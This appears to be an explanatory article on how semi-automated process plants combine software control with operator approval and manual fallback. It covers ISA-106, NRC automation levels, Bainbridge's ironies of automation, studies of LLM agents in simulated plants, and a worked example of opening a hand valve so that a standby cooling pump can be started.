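# Operator Approval and Manual Fallback in Semi-Automated Industrial Control

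## How a partly automated plant is run

A process plant makes its product by moving material through vessels, pipes, pumps and heaters under controlled conditions. Oil refineries and chemical works are the usual examples, and nuclear power stations pose many of the same control problems. Computers do part of the work of running such a plant, and people do the rest. Software may hold a reactor at the right temperature for weeks without help, but when the unit restarts after cleaning, someone may have to go out to the equipment and turn a valve by hand.

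Manual fallback and approval gates connect the automated work to the human work. Manual fallback lets people take over a step, or a whole task, that the automation cannot start or finish. An approval gate holds a proposed action until an authorised person accepts or refuses it. Both are built on several layers of equipment, and it is hard to understand what an operator is approving or taking over without knowing what each layer does.

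### The layers of control

The smallest unit of automatic control is the feedback loop. Suppose the water in a tank should be two metres deep. A sensor measures the level, and a controller compares it with the two-metre target, called the setpoint. The controller then opens or closes a valve on the inlet pipe to reduce the difference, and the cycle repeats. *Process Control Term Definitions Summary*, a training text, calls this a closed loop because the control action depends on the result, whereas in an open loop the action goes ahead whatever the result.

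A loop can also hide a fault. NUREG-0700, the control-room design guidelines from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of a leaking tank. As long as the automation can replace the water fast enough, the level stays correct and the operators may not know about the leak.

Loops like this one, automatic sequences and the operators' screens make up the basic process control system (BPCS). EEMUA's *Basic Process Control System* defines a BPCS as a system that takes in signals from the process, its equipment, other programmable systems or an operator, and sends out signals that make the plant behave as desired. The definition excludes any system that performs a safety function with a claimed safety integrity level of 1 or above, on a scale of 1 to 4 that grades how dependable a safety function has to be.

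The BPCS is excluded because nobody should count on it for protection. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) observes that companies install process control mainly for economic reasons. HSE does not let designers claim fewer than one dangerous control-system failure per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. A risk assessment should count a BPCS failure among the events that can start an accident.

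Alarms are the next layer, and they depend partly on people. exida's *Alarm Management* explains that, under the industry definition, an alarm uses sound or light to alert the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that needs a timely response. A message for a maintenance technician therefore does not qualify, nor does a notice of a normal condition, which can include a stopped pump. Alarms provide protection only if the operator responds correctly, so their reliability depends on the operator's. HSE estimates that operators typically fail to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. It accepts a rate as low as one in a hundred only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

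The safety instrumented system (SIS) is a separate system above the alarms. Robinson (2023), in *ISA-106*, describes its job as placing or keeping the process in a safe state. It does this mainly through trips, which shut equipment down or otherwise make it safe when a measurement crosses a limit. Someone normally has to reset a trip afterwards. An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks or forces an action when a stated condition holds. The protective interlocks that HSE describes block actions that could start a hazard, whether an operator or the control system attempts them, and release automatically once the condition clears. HSE wants protective systems to be independent enough of the BPCS that one failed sensor, cable or power supply does not disable both.

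The control-room operator supervises the plant from a console and can change setpoints, equipment states and modes. A mode, such as manual or automatic, determines how a controller behaves. The field operator works at the equipment, opening hand valves and reading local gauges. The two operators often need each other to finish a job, and each sees things the other doesn't.

### Why startup, shutdown and faults lean on procedures

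The NRC describes a procedure as a series of decision and action steps, typically written down, that plant personnel perform to reach a goal safely and efficiently. An action step pairs a verb with an object, such as "start pump". In a decision step, the operator evaluates a condition and chooses what to do next. In nuclear procedures in particular, operators branch from one part to another, or into a different procedure, and some steps stay in force while others proceed.

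Steady running needs relatively little of this because the plant is already where it should be and the loops correct small departures. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) defines startup as a planned series of steps from an idle state to normal operation, and shutdown as the reverse. Startup differs from steady running because the order and timing of these steps matter, and no single setpoint captures them. HSE's *Operating procedures* gives the example of a furnace, which can explode if the fuel ignites late. Holding the fuel flow exactly at its setpoint does not prevent this.

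Startup is also when the automation helps least. CSB's *After Katrina* (2005) warned plants restarting after the hurricane that many activities go on at once during startup and that operators run many normally automatic systems by hand. *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, adds that instructions may be inexact, hand valves may be in the wrong position, and crews may have had little practice because a continuous plant may start up so seldom.

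The NRC explains that an emergency procedure spares operators from having to devise a plan during an emergency, because its developers worked out the necessary actions in advance. Operators must still judge whether they have the right procedure, and on rare occasions they have to modify it because the plant is in a condition that the procedure's writers did not foresee.

Accident figures also suggest that startup is riskier than normal operation, though less clearly than people who quote them tend to imply. The CSB repeats an industry estimate that incidents occur five times more often during startup than in normal operation, but the estimate comes from a 1992 survey of large property losses. It also cites a 2010 refinery study that found half of all incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The board's own 2005 count was lower. Of the 38 significant incidents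 it had investigated since 1998, three (8 percent) happened while continuous equipment was starting up, not counting batch startups. Still, those three incidents killed 22 people, and 8 percent is a lot for a phase that takes up a small part of a plant's life.

Accidents can also happen in equipment that is shut down. At First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, in 2002, steam leaked through manual valves into a distillation column that had been shut down for five weeks and that staff believed was isolated. The steam heated 1,200 gallons of leftover chemical until it decomposed and exploded, injuring three workers.

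### Command, perform, verify

The International Society of Automation (ISA), which writes standards for industrial control, divides each task in an automated procedure into three parts. The command triggers the action, the perform part carries it out, and the verify part confirms that it worked. The next task receives its notification to begin only after that confirmation. Lydon (2020) describes this scheme on ISA's site in *Completely automate and eliminate operators*, as do Wilkins and Tennant on ISA's blog in *Managing Infrequent Operational Procedures Is Critical to Safe Process Manufacturing*. Both accounts allow people and machines to share a single task, so a person may verify what a machine did, or the reverse.

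A person or a machine can do each of the three parts, so there are eight possible splits. For example, if a valve has a motor and a position switch, software can send the command to open it, the motor can turn the stem, and the switch can report "open", with nobody involved. If the switch is broken, a field operator has to go and look. If the valve has only a handwheel, software can still issue the command as an instruction on a screen, but a person has to turn the wheel, and a flow meter further down the pipe may verify that the valve is open.

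Verification is the easiest part for designers to get wrong, because a convenient signal may be only indirect evidence of the condition that matters. HSE asks for diagnostics that reveal a failure as directly as possible. For a stirred reactor, it recommends measuring agitator torque, since a shaft that has lost its blades still turns at the right speed. For cooling, it recommends measuring water flow instead of relying on a signal that the pump has stopped.

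The scheme can also separate three kinds of procedure. In a manual procedure, people command and perform every step. In a fully automated one, the machine commands, performs and verifies every step once someone or something has started it. A semi-automated procedure mixes the two. For example, the NRC mentions an automatic reactor startup in which operators still have to open a manual valve partway through. In its guidance on procedures, HSE asks companies to mark clearly where human intervention stops and reliance on the control system begins.

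In ISA's usage, a control-room operator who starts a pump by clicking on a screen performs a manual operation, even though the control system sends the signal. For fallback, a narrower definition is more useful. A tool is any function through which the automation can read or change the plant, such as "read reactor temperature" or "start pump". A manual step is one that a person performs because no available and permitted tool can perform it.

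### The ISA-106 standard

The command, perform and verify scheme comes from ISA's work on automating procedures in continuous plants, which began with a committee in 2010. Technical reports followed in 2013 and 2017, and the standard, ANSI/ISA-106.00.01, came out in 2023. The 2013 report, *Procedure Automation for Continuous Process Operations*, supplied the models and vocabulary and discussed styles of automation from manual to fully automated.

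According to ISA (2023), the standard is meant to make procedure automation more uniform and to reduce the risk, cost and errors of building it. It covers startup, shutdown, abnormal situations, holds and changes of feed or product in continuous processes, but not batch processes. It applies to procedures in the BPCS and their interfaces with the SIS, but not to procedures inside the SIS. It also covers interaction with manual procedures, such as the hand-off between software and a person operating a valve by hand, but not the manual procedures themselves.

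The standard defines two automation styles. Sequence-based control translates a standard operating procedure directly into commands that change the state of one device after another. State-based control treats the unit as cycling through conditions, from startup to running to shutdown and back, and it suits designs in which no module has several steps active at once. ISA regards the styles as very similar and leaves companies to choose based on their automation philosophy and the capabilities of their BPCS.

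Wilkins and Tennant describe the automation of startup on an acrylic acid unit at the chemical company Evonik. The unit has two reactors and four distillation columns, and it shut down often for cleaning. The best operators could restart it in under three hours, but they were not always on shift, and startups often took more than four hours. After automation, the unit matched or beat the best operators every time. Compared with the operators' average, reactor startup took 70 percent less time and column startup 30 percent less. Both writers work for Yokogawa, which sells control systems, and one well-chosen unit is weak evidence about the typical plant. The result is still plausible, because most of the gain came from removing the difference between good shifts and ordinary ones.

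### Approving, supervising and taking over

Knowing who performs a step does not settle who has authority over it. The NRC sorts automation in nuclear plants into five levels.

| Level | What the automation does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Nothing | Perform every task |
| Shared operation | Performs some tasks | Perform the others by hand |
| Operation by consent | Acts when operators direct it to | Monitor closely, approve actions, intervene if needed |
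| Operation by exception | Runs essentially alone unless specified situations arise | Approve critical decisions, intervene if needed |
| Autonomous operation | Runs alone; operators cannot normally disable it | Monitor, and back it up where feasible and permitted |

A reactor startup shows the difference between consent and exception. Under consent, the operator authorises the first sequence, the automation completes it and stops, and the operator checks the result before authorising the next. Under exception, the automation checks its own result and moves on, stopping to notify the operator only if something unexpected happens.

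Definitions of "exception" differ. Choi and Kim (2026), in *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors*, define it as a veto, in which the system announces an action and carries it out unless the operator rejects it within a set time. Under the NRC's definition, the operator hears nothing about routine actions and must explicitly approve critical ones. Anyone comparing two "exception" systems should check which definition each uses.

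A good way to tell control arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing. An action that needs prior approval does not happen, while one that the operator supervises with the power to intervene goes ahead. When the operator has taken over, nothing gets done, because the operator is the one who acts. The same equipment can move between these arrangements. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) describes a computerised procedure that normally runs a block of steps by consent, but which operators can switch to shared operation when they want to control each step themselves.

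O'Hara and colleagues say that people should generally be able to redirect the automation, stop it and take control. They make an exception for actions that people cannot perform reliably in the time available, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor. An SIS trip is one such action, and it does not wait for operator approval.

### A cooling pump trips

In an invented example, pump P-1 supplies cooling water to a chemical reactor running an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. P-1 trips. A standby pump, P-2, is available, and the system has a tool that can start it. But P-2 draws its water through a suction valve, HV-2, which is closed. HV-2 is a hand valve with no motor, so no tool can open it, and it has no position sensor, so operators in the control room cannot see whether it is open. The reactor temperature is 60 °C and rising, and the SIS will trip the reactor at 75 °C.

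This task looks easy to automate, but a field operator has to reach HV-2. *Automating continuous process operations*, by Nazer and Wray, who co-chaired the ISA-106 committee, lists the automatic swapping of redundant pumps among the aims of the committee's work. Lydon also names starting a redundant pump as a good use for automated procedures, but adds that such jobs normally require communication with someone physically at the equipment, here the field operator.

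If the temperature climbs at a steady *r* degrees a minute, the 15-degree margin lasts 15/*r* minutes, which is 15 minutes at one degree a minute and five minutes at three. The actual time is probably shorter, because exothermic reactions tend to speed up as they get hotter. In that time, the field operator has to find the valve, open it and report back before P-2 can be of any use.

The system can start P-2, but doing so can mislead the operator. If the suction valve, HV-2, is still shut, the motor may run and the console may show "P-2 running" while little or no water reaches the reactor and the pump may be damaged. Requiring approval for the start does not solve this problem, because no instrument shows the control-room operator whether HV-2 is open. The operator would also be deciding while the temperature rises, with the SIS set to act at 75 °C whatever the decision.

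## Why the automated tools cannot carry out some steps

Opening HV-2 is a manual step because the valve has no motor. Other steps are manual for different reasons and need different remedies. For example, fitting a motor does not help with a step that the software is not authorized to perform.

### Causes of manual steps

The simplest reason is that a valve or switch has no actuator, the motor or other device that moves it on command. Someone then has to operate it by hand from a written procedure, as the consultancy ARC Advisory Group notes. ARC calls a field operator who does this in coordination with the control system "virtual I/O", after the input and output connections that normally link the system to the plant.

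If a sensor is missing, the software can act but cannot detect whether the action worked. Lydon's examples of jobs that normally need someone at the equipment include the standby pump and a performance test on a valve in service.

Equipment used in an automated step can also fail. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a chemical plant in which AI agents respond to faults. One fault prevents a hydrogen vent valve from opening beyond 20 percent. The control system still accepts a command to open it further, but the valve does not move.

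Sometimes the equipment works but the software is not allowed to use it. The agents in OperAItor must never bypass a protective interlock. Under one set of rules in the study, they also must not change setpoints once the plant has tripped.

Poor evidence is another cause. In the same simulated plant, a restricted vent and a pressure sensor that reads low have similar early symptoms. A simple rule-based diagnosis ranked a fault that was actually present first in 14 of 20 scenarios, and the best language model did so in 18. Every method ranked such a fault in its top three in all 20. So the system can usually narrow down the possible faults, but it may not have enough evidence to choose between two remedies. A field operator might get that evidence by reading a local pressure gauge.

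Wilkins and Tennant report that companies see little point in automating a step that happens once a year and that a qualified operator can handle, and add that the operator may not be there next time. Programming an old control system can also be expensive, and an engineer cannot write code for a procedure that nobody has documented properly.

Finally, some faults cannot be fixed with the available actions. If a condenser loses most of its cooling, it may not condense enough vapour even with the cooling-water valve fully open. Calling the next step "manual" helps only if a person can do something the tools cannot.

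### Known at design time or discovered in operation

| Cause | When people usually learn of it | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| No actuator | Design | A motor or other actuator |
| No sensor | Design | A sensor that measures the effect |
| Failed equipment | Operation | Repair or a standby |
| No authority, or the wrong mode | Design for the rules, operation for the mode | Approval or a change of mode |
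| Poor evidence | Operation | Another measurement |
| Too rare to automate | Design | A documented and programmed procedure |
| No action cures the fault | Either | New equipment; otherwise, a safe shutdown |

If designers know in advance that a step will be manual, they can write the instruction, train people to follow it and measure how long it takes to walk to the valve. They can do this for HV-2, because the plant's drawings show that it has no motor. When a failure makes a step manual, operators may have to work out what to do during the disturbance, on equipment they normally leave to the automation.

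Designers may know that a step will involve a person without knowing when it will occur. One example is refilling the magazines of blocks in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a small factory that assembles wooden blocks on plates. When a magazine runs out, the software can request a refill, but it has to wait for an operator's confirmation before it continues.

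### Sorting a step

A system can sort steps as it runs with a short routine like the one below, which combines checks that recent systems make separately. For example, *SOPRAG* (2026), a method for retrieving industrial procedures, includes a scheme for matching procedure steps to software tools. In Köhle and colleagues' factory, the system removes any tool from an agent's list that the current state rules out, such as the inspection tool when the plate is not yet in the inspection module.

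1. State the effect that the step must have on the plant, and the measurement that would confirm it.
2. Search for a tool that can produce this effect. If there is none, mark the step manual.
3. Check that the equipment behind the tool works. If it does not, look for another tool, and mark the step manual if the search fails.
4. Check permission. If the rules or the current mode forbid the tool, treat it as unavailable. If it needs approval, note that.
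5. Check the preconditions, meaning whatever must already be true for the action to work safely. If one is false or unknown, make it a required effect of its own and return to step 1.
6. Execute the action or, if it needs approval, request that first. Then compare the measurement with the required effect.

The system should also check whether a person can finish a manual step in time. If nobody can, it should report this to the operator instead of issuing an instruction that cannot work.

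The routine also assumes that a plan may contain steps that software cannot perform. Not every system allows this. Under the plan-review instructions in *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents in industrial maintenance, a plan is invalid if any action exceeds the agents' capabilities and incomplete if it omits a crucial step. If a plant applied both rules to P-2, no plan could pass, because a plan that included opening HV-2 would be invalid and a plan without it would be incomplete.

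### The cooling pump, sorted

In the cooling-pump example, the required effect is a flow of cooling water to the reactor. The search finds the tool "start P-2". The pump is available, and we assume the system may start it with the control-room operator's approval. The tool's precondition is that valve HV-2 is open. The system cannot detect whether it is, so "HV-2 open" becomes a required effect. No tool can produce it, so the system marks it manual. A field operator opens the valve and reports back, the control-room operator approves the start, and the system starts the pump.

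This result depends on how the designer words the required effect. If the effect is written as "P-2 running", the routine finds the tool, starts the pump, reads back "running" and counts the step as complete while HV-2 is still shut. Listing an open HV-2 as a precondition would prevent this, but someone could forget to list it. Requiring a measured flow of water would expose the mistake whether or not HV-2 was listed.

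A manual step can also take too long. Suppose reaching and opening HV-2 takes eight minutes. That may be fast enough if the temperature is rising by one degree a minute, which leaves 15 minutes, but not if it is rising by three, which leaves five. In the second case, the system should look for a different effect, such as slower heating. Cutting the feed might slow the heating immediately, if less feed means less heat in this particular reactor.

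### The permitted commands in OperAItor

OperAItor describes a larger but still bounded set of tools. Its simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor, then purifies the acetone in a distillation column. The plant has eight control loops, five pairs of duty and standby pumps, and eleven protective interlocks. An agent built on a large language model, an AI system that generates text, chooses which commands to propose, and Vyas and Mercangöz mainly compare ways of checking those proposals.

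The agent can change the setpoint of any of the eight loops within a fixed range, change the feed rate, start an available standby pump, request auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It can also acknowledge alarms and ask to reset certain interlocks after conditions have recovered. A plan can contain up to three commands. The agent cannot retune a controller, set a valve position directly, change a trip limit, or bypass the SIS.

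There is also no command for sending a person to the equipment. The simulated plant does not need one for its pumps, because starting the standby pump is enough to restore the flow and nothing like HV-2 blocks it.

A permitted command may still fail to have its intended effect. For each valve or other input, the simulator distinguishes four values: the BPCS's request, the request after any change by the agent, the command after any interlock override, and what the equipment delivers. If a fault limits the hydrogen vent to 20 percent open and the reactor pressure reaches 4 bar, the BPCS requests more venting, the agent lowers the pressure setpoint, and an interlock commands the vent fully open. These are sensible responses, but the vent still opens only 20 percent, and a log of the commands alone would not reveal the fault.

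### Condenser faults with no single cure

Four of the study's 20 scenarios involve a loss of cooling in the condenser, which turns vapour from the top of the column back into liquid. In one scenario this is the only fault. The others add a pump trip and, in two cases, a sensor error or a leak as well. Vyas and Mercangöz calculate the available cooling as

*Q* = *UA* × *u* × *η* × (*T*<sub>top</sub> − *T*<sub>water</sub>)

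where *UA* describes the condenser's capacity to transfer heat, *u* is the opening of the cooling-water valve, *η* is the condenser's effectiveness, and the bracket is the temperature difference between the top of the column and the water. In normal running the valve is about 60 percent open and *η* is 1, so *u* × *η* is 0.6. The fault cuts *η* to 0.2. Even with the valve fully open, *u* × *η* is then only 0.2, which at the same temperatures gives a third of the normal cooling.

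Other commands might help by reducing the amount of vapour. Vyas and Mercangöz tested this by projecting the effect of each action on its own, starting when the monitoring system confirmed the fault. They tried standby pumps, feed changes, hydrogen blowdown, emergency cooling, and new temperature setpoints at the top and bottom of the column. None of these actions kept the plant within its safety limits in any of the four scenarios, so the selection rule produced an escalation.

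Vyas and Mercangöz note that this does not rule out a combination of actions, extra equipment or a different protection system. In the main runs, where agents could combine up to three commands, most configurations still ended in a plant stop in these scenarios. This is some evidence that no easy combination works, but language models chose those plans, and a systematic search might find better ones.

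The analysis also left out manual work in the field. For example, if a blocked strainer had caused the loss of cooling, a field operator might be able to clear it, which no command in the set could do. The operator would have little time, because without intervention the plant tripped between about 9 and 13 minutes after the first fault. Escalation is useful if someone can act within that time. Otherwise, a controlled shutdown is the better plan.

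### Tools that report success without a physical effect

The hardest failure to classify is one in which the tool appears to work. Köhle and colleagues built two such faults into their simulated factory: an assembly machine reported inserting blocks when it had placed none, and a conveyor reported moving a plate that had not moved. They tested three arrangements of AI agents, with ten runs of each.

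| Arrangement | Runs solved, assembly fault | Runs solved, conveyor fault |
|---|---|---|
| One agent controls every machine | 10 | 4 |
| Agents message each other directly | 10 | 5 |
| A coordinator directs the other agents | 7 | 10 |

Agents could catch the assembly fault because a separate inspection machine examined the product. For the conveyor fault, they relied on a record of each plate's position, which the simulation kept up to date. When Köhle and colleagues took this record away from the single agent, it solved the conveyor fault in only two runs, down from four. With only ten runs, that difference could be chance, but a reasonable explanation is that without a separate record, the agent could not tell a broken conveyor from its own mistake about the plate's position.

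The simulation makes recovery easier than it would be in many plants. The simulated factory had a second assembly machine and a second route around the conveyor, so the agents could bypass the fault once they had found it. If P-2 is the only standby pump and it runs without moving water, the system has no other pump to switch to. The operator then has to do the step manually, and learns this only after the system has reported the step complete.

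Real equipment can also do what the command says and still produce the wrong result. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes AI agents operating a microscope that images surfaces with a fine probe. One agent gradually raised the strength of a shaking motion, which made each shake last far longer than intended, and the human operator had to correct it. A plant should therefore check the physical effect with a measurement independent of the tool, and stop trusting the tool when its output doesn't match that measurement.

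### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Each cause of manual steps, taken alone, looks like an ordinary engineering problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about process plants, examined the job that the manual steps together create for the operator.

Bainbridge begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to eliminate them. She notes that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. The designer also leaves the operator whatever tasks he or she cannot automate, without choosing them because people do them well or because they make a sensible job together. Bainbridge calls them "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and says that designers may give little thought to supporting them.

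The operator's remaining work is mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners make it swing around the target. After monitoring for a long time, an experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. The operator also needs knowledge of the plant, which people retain by using that knowledge, and an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but someone who has to take over suddenly does not have it. People usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

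Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little is happening on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is also poorly placed to judge those decisions.

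She also argued that if an operator merely carries out the computer's instructions, the computer could just as well drive a more reliable device. By that standard, HV-2 should have a motor, unless the cost is too high or the field operator does something useful there besides turning the wheel. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions do not cover the situation.

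Her remedies include a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she says training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of set responses. She concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the largest investment in training.

Operators sometimes switch to manual control on their own initiative. Bainbridge knew of a plant where they did this on night shifts unless managers were present. Decades later, Wilkins and Tennant also described operators who put everything in manual when they did not trust an automated procedure.

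*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument that draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. The process control studies it cites compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones. They do not show how quickly an experienced operator gets worse, which is a question for experiments on takeover. The paper's point about the tasks left to operators follows from how designers choose what to automate, so it does not depend on that rate.

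### Choosing what people should do

Designers could respond to Bainbridge by choosing the human tasks deliberately. She thought it was no longer enough to give each task to whichever does it better, person or machine, because this ignores how people and computers work together and how people keep their skills. The well-known Fitts list, read literally, divides tasks this way. It is older than her paper and comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. In the list, people were better at improvising, exercising judgement and recalling relevant facts, and machines were better at fast and precise responses, repetitive work and doing many things at once.

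de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list. They think it captures the most important regularity of automation, which is that people automate what machines do better. They also show that the 1951 report had already recognised that operators need to maintain their skills. But they defend the list as a scientific theory that explains allocation decisions already made, and not as a guide for engineers. That leaves Bainbridge's complaint about design mostly unanswered.

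Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject this way of dividing up "who does what" altogether, arguing that automation changes the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, trace the mistake to the "substitution principle", an assumption that Bainbridge did not explicitly address. It holds that a machine can take over a person's task without unintended effects elsewhere, which they say is generally true only when the parts of a system do not interact.

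If the plant fits a motor to HV-2, for example, the field operator no longer has to walk to the pump, and nobody is there to notice a leaking seal on the way. The critics are right that such effects matter, but even if the plant abandons allocation as a method, someone still has to decide whether to buy the motor.

Nuclear regulators have kept the division of tasks between people and machines as a formal part of design. Pulliam, Price and colleagues described a general method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1983. Designers using a more recent NRC decision tree first determine whether safety requires full automation. If it does but full automation is not achievable, they automate everything they can, which again leaves people with whatever remains. If safety does not require full automation, they determine what people must do before deciding how much of the rest to automate,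 so the human role is at least chosen deliberately.

In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role…* (2025), Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues at the NRC review 123 sources and conclude that full automation is seldom both mandatory and achievable. Many of the sources warn against automating every task that could be automated, and most favour a moderate level of automation. The 111 that discuss keeping people involved prefer dynamic allocation, in which tasks move between people and machines as conditions change. For example, an operator with too little to do might take back a task from the automation and so stay in practice.

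Such wide agreement is less persuasive because the review summarises what researchers recommend without combining their measured results, and about 39 percent of the sources use purely qualitative methods. Dynamic allocation also needs a task that both the person and the machine can perform. A plant can hand a temperature loop to an operator for an hour to keep them in practice. But the software cannot open HV-2, and if the duty pump rarely fails, field operators will practise opening it only in drills.

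## How a manual procedure is generated and its completion confirmed

When the sorting routine finds no tool that can open HV-2, it outputs only the required effect, "HV-2 open", and the label "manual". A person or program then has to turn this into an instruction that a field operator can follow in a pump house while the reactor heats up. After the operator has acted, control room staff need evidence that the valve is open before anyone starts P-2.

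### What the instruction has to contain

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, followed nuclear field operators on their rounds and modeled how a worker completes one step of a procedure. *Computer-Based Procedures for Field Workers* (Oxstrand and Bly, 2016) describes the model. The worker reads the step, checks that it is the right one, considers whether other steps depend on it, and finds the equipment. The worker then compares the equipment's label with the procedure, checks the starting conditions, predicts what should happen, acts, and compares the response with the prediction. If something does not match, the worker has to evaluate the situation and may have to call a supervisor.

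The worker needs information for each of these actions and has to remember or guess whatever the instruction leaves out. The table gives a full set of fields for HV-2. The tags, readings and times in it are invented.

| Field | Entry for HV-2 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Let water reach standby pump P-2, so that it can replace P-1 |
| Equipment tag and location | HV-2, handwheel valve on the suction pipe of P-2, north wall of the pump house; photograph attached |
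| Preconditions | P-2 stopped, its local switch on "remote"; no lock or maintenance tag on HV-2 or P-2; no leak |
| Action | Turn the handwheel slowly anticlockwise until it stops |
| Expected response | The valve stem rises, and suction gauge PG-2 settles near 2 bar |
| Limits | PG-2 between 1.8 and 2.2 bar |
| Time available | Report within 12 minutes; the job normally takes 9 |
| Stop conditions | A lock or tag, a leak, a wheel that will not turn, an evacuation alarm, or a recall from the control room |
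| Who performs it | The field operator whom the control-room operator names |
| How to report completion | By radio: valve tag, wheel position and PG-2 reading |

The tag and location matter because an operator can open the wrong valve, which is how a widely studied accident at a polyvinyl chloride plant began, according to AIChE's *Mobile Tools to Supplement Operating Procedures* (2022). The check for locks and tags matters because whoever closed HV-2 may have done so to protect a colleague working on the pump.

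Knowing a procedure's purpose helps operators when the plant does not behave as the writer expected. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) describes a study of crews in complex nuclear emergencies, some of whom had a tool that displayed the procedure's high-level intention. When crews deliberately did something the current step did not direct, the result was positive 67 percent of the time. This suggests that operators can often adapt a procedure sensibly, but that they should call the control room first, since a third of the adaptations did not have positive results. The figure does not show that displaying the intention helped.

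The whole job takes 12 minutes: eight to reach and open HV-2, one to read the gauge and report, one to approve and start P-2, and two for the new flow to stop the temperature rising. The reactor has a 15-degree margin, so the job succeeds only if the temperature rises by no more than 1.25 °C a minute. At one degree a minute, there are three minutes to spare, and the field report has to arrive before the reactor passes 72 °C. The software should keep recalculating this limit as the temperature rises.

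### The full procedure for HV-2

The full procedure includes the instruction to the field operator and the steps the control-room operator and the software take before and after someone turns the wheel. It assumes a flow meter, FT-2, on the pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor.

| Step | Who | What to do | Continue when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software | Block the command that starts P-2. Calculate the time left before the reactor trips. | At least 12 minutes remain; otherwise alert the control-room operator and propose another response |
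| 2 | Control-room operator | Check that the instruction fits the plant's condition. Send it to a named field operator. | The field operator repeats back the tag and the action |
| 3 | Field operator | Go to HV-2. Compare its label with the instruction, or scan its barcode. | The tags match |
| 4 | Field operator | Look for locks, maintenance tags and leaks. Check that P-2 is stopped and on "remote". Read PG-2. | Every precondition is true |
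| 5 | Field operator | Open HV-2 slowly until the wheel stops. | The stem has risen fully |
| 6 | Field operator | Read PG-2 again. Stand clear of P-2 and report. | The control room acknowledges the report |
| 7 | Control-room operator | Enter the report and the reading. | PG-2 is between 1.8 and 2.2 bar |
| 8 | Software | Remove the block and request approval to start P-2. | The operator decides |
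| 9 | Control-room operator | Approve or refuse the start. | The operator approves |
| 10 | Software | Start P-2 and read FT-2. Stop P-2 if the flow is still below 40 m³ an hour after 30 seconds. | The flow is above the limit |
| 11 | Field operator | Watch PG-2 and the pump from a safe distance. Report a leak, unusual noise or a reading below 1.2 bar. | The control room releases the field operator |
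| 12 | Control-room operator | Check that the reactor temperature has stopped rising. Close the procedure. | – |

If the reactor reaches the recalculated limit before step 7 is complete, the control-room operator recalls the field operator and switches to the shutdown procedure. The block in step 1 prevents another operator or an automatic sequence from starting P-2 while the field operator is working beside it.

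The field operator reads PG-2 before touching the valve to get a baseline for the second reading. If the gauge already shows 2 bar, HV-2 may be open after all, or the pipe may hold trapped pressure. In either case, a reading of 2 bar after step 5 is no evidence that turning the wheel did anything.

### Retrieving an approved procedure

A plant can get the text of such an instruction by retrieving a procedure it has already approved, filling a template from plant data, or having a language model draft it.

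Retrieval suits HV-2 because a writer can prepare the instruction long before P-1 trips. A procedure writer, an experienced field operator and an engineer responsible for the pumps should review it in advance. During the event, the control-room operator only has to check that the software has found the current revision and that the instruction fits the situation.

Finding the current revision of a procedure can be hard. At the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, workers used INL's handheld procedures from the summer of 2015 until the plant changed the underlying procedures. Oxstrand and Bly report that the researchers did not know about the change, so they did not update the handheld version. Vogtle staff later suggested that the device should fetch the latest approved version from the plant's work management system.

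A current procedure can also be the wrong one for the situation. France's four N4 reactors have a system that selects the emergency procedure based on the state of the plant. Fernandes and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the selected strategy did not always suit the situation as the operators saw it. The analysis also found signs that operators relied too much on the system, accepting its recommendation when in doubt.

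Sometimes there is no written procedure to retrieve. According to PTQ (2026), a refining trade magazine, the most frequent root cause of procedural failures, at 42.7 percent, is incomplete coverage, meaning gaps in the written guidance for conditions that operators routinely meet.

### Filling a template from plant data

A template keeps the approved wording and leaves blanks for details such as the tag, location and limits. Oxstrand and Bly (2017), in *Implementing Computer-Based Procedures*, recommend a related authoring tool, in which the writer chooses components and actions from predefined sets and saves finished steps in a library. The writer does not need to program, and new procedures take less time to write as the library grows.

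A good template can make bad data look official. If the equipment database wrongly lists HV-3 as the suction valve of P-2, the template produces a clear, correctly formatted instruction to open the wrong valve. An error in a shared step also appears in every procedure that uses that step.

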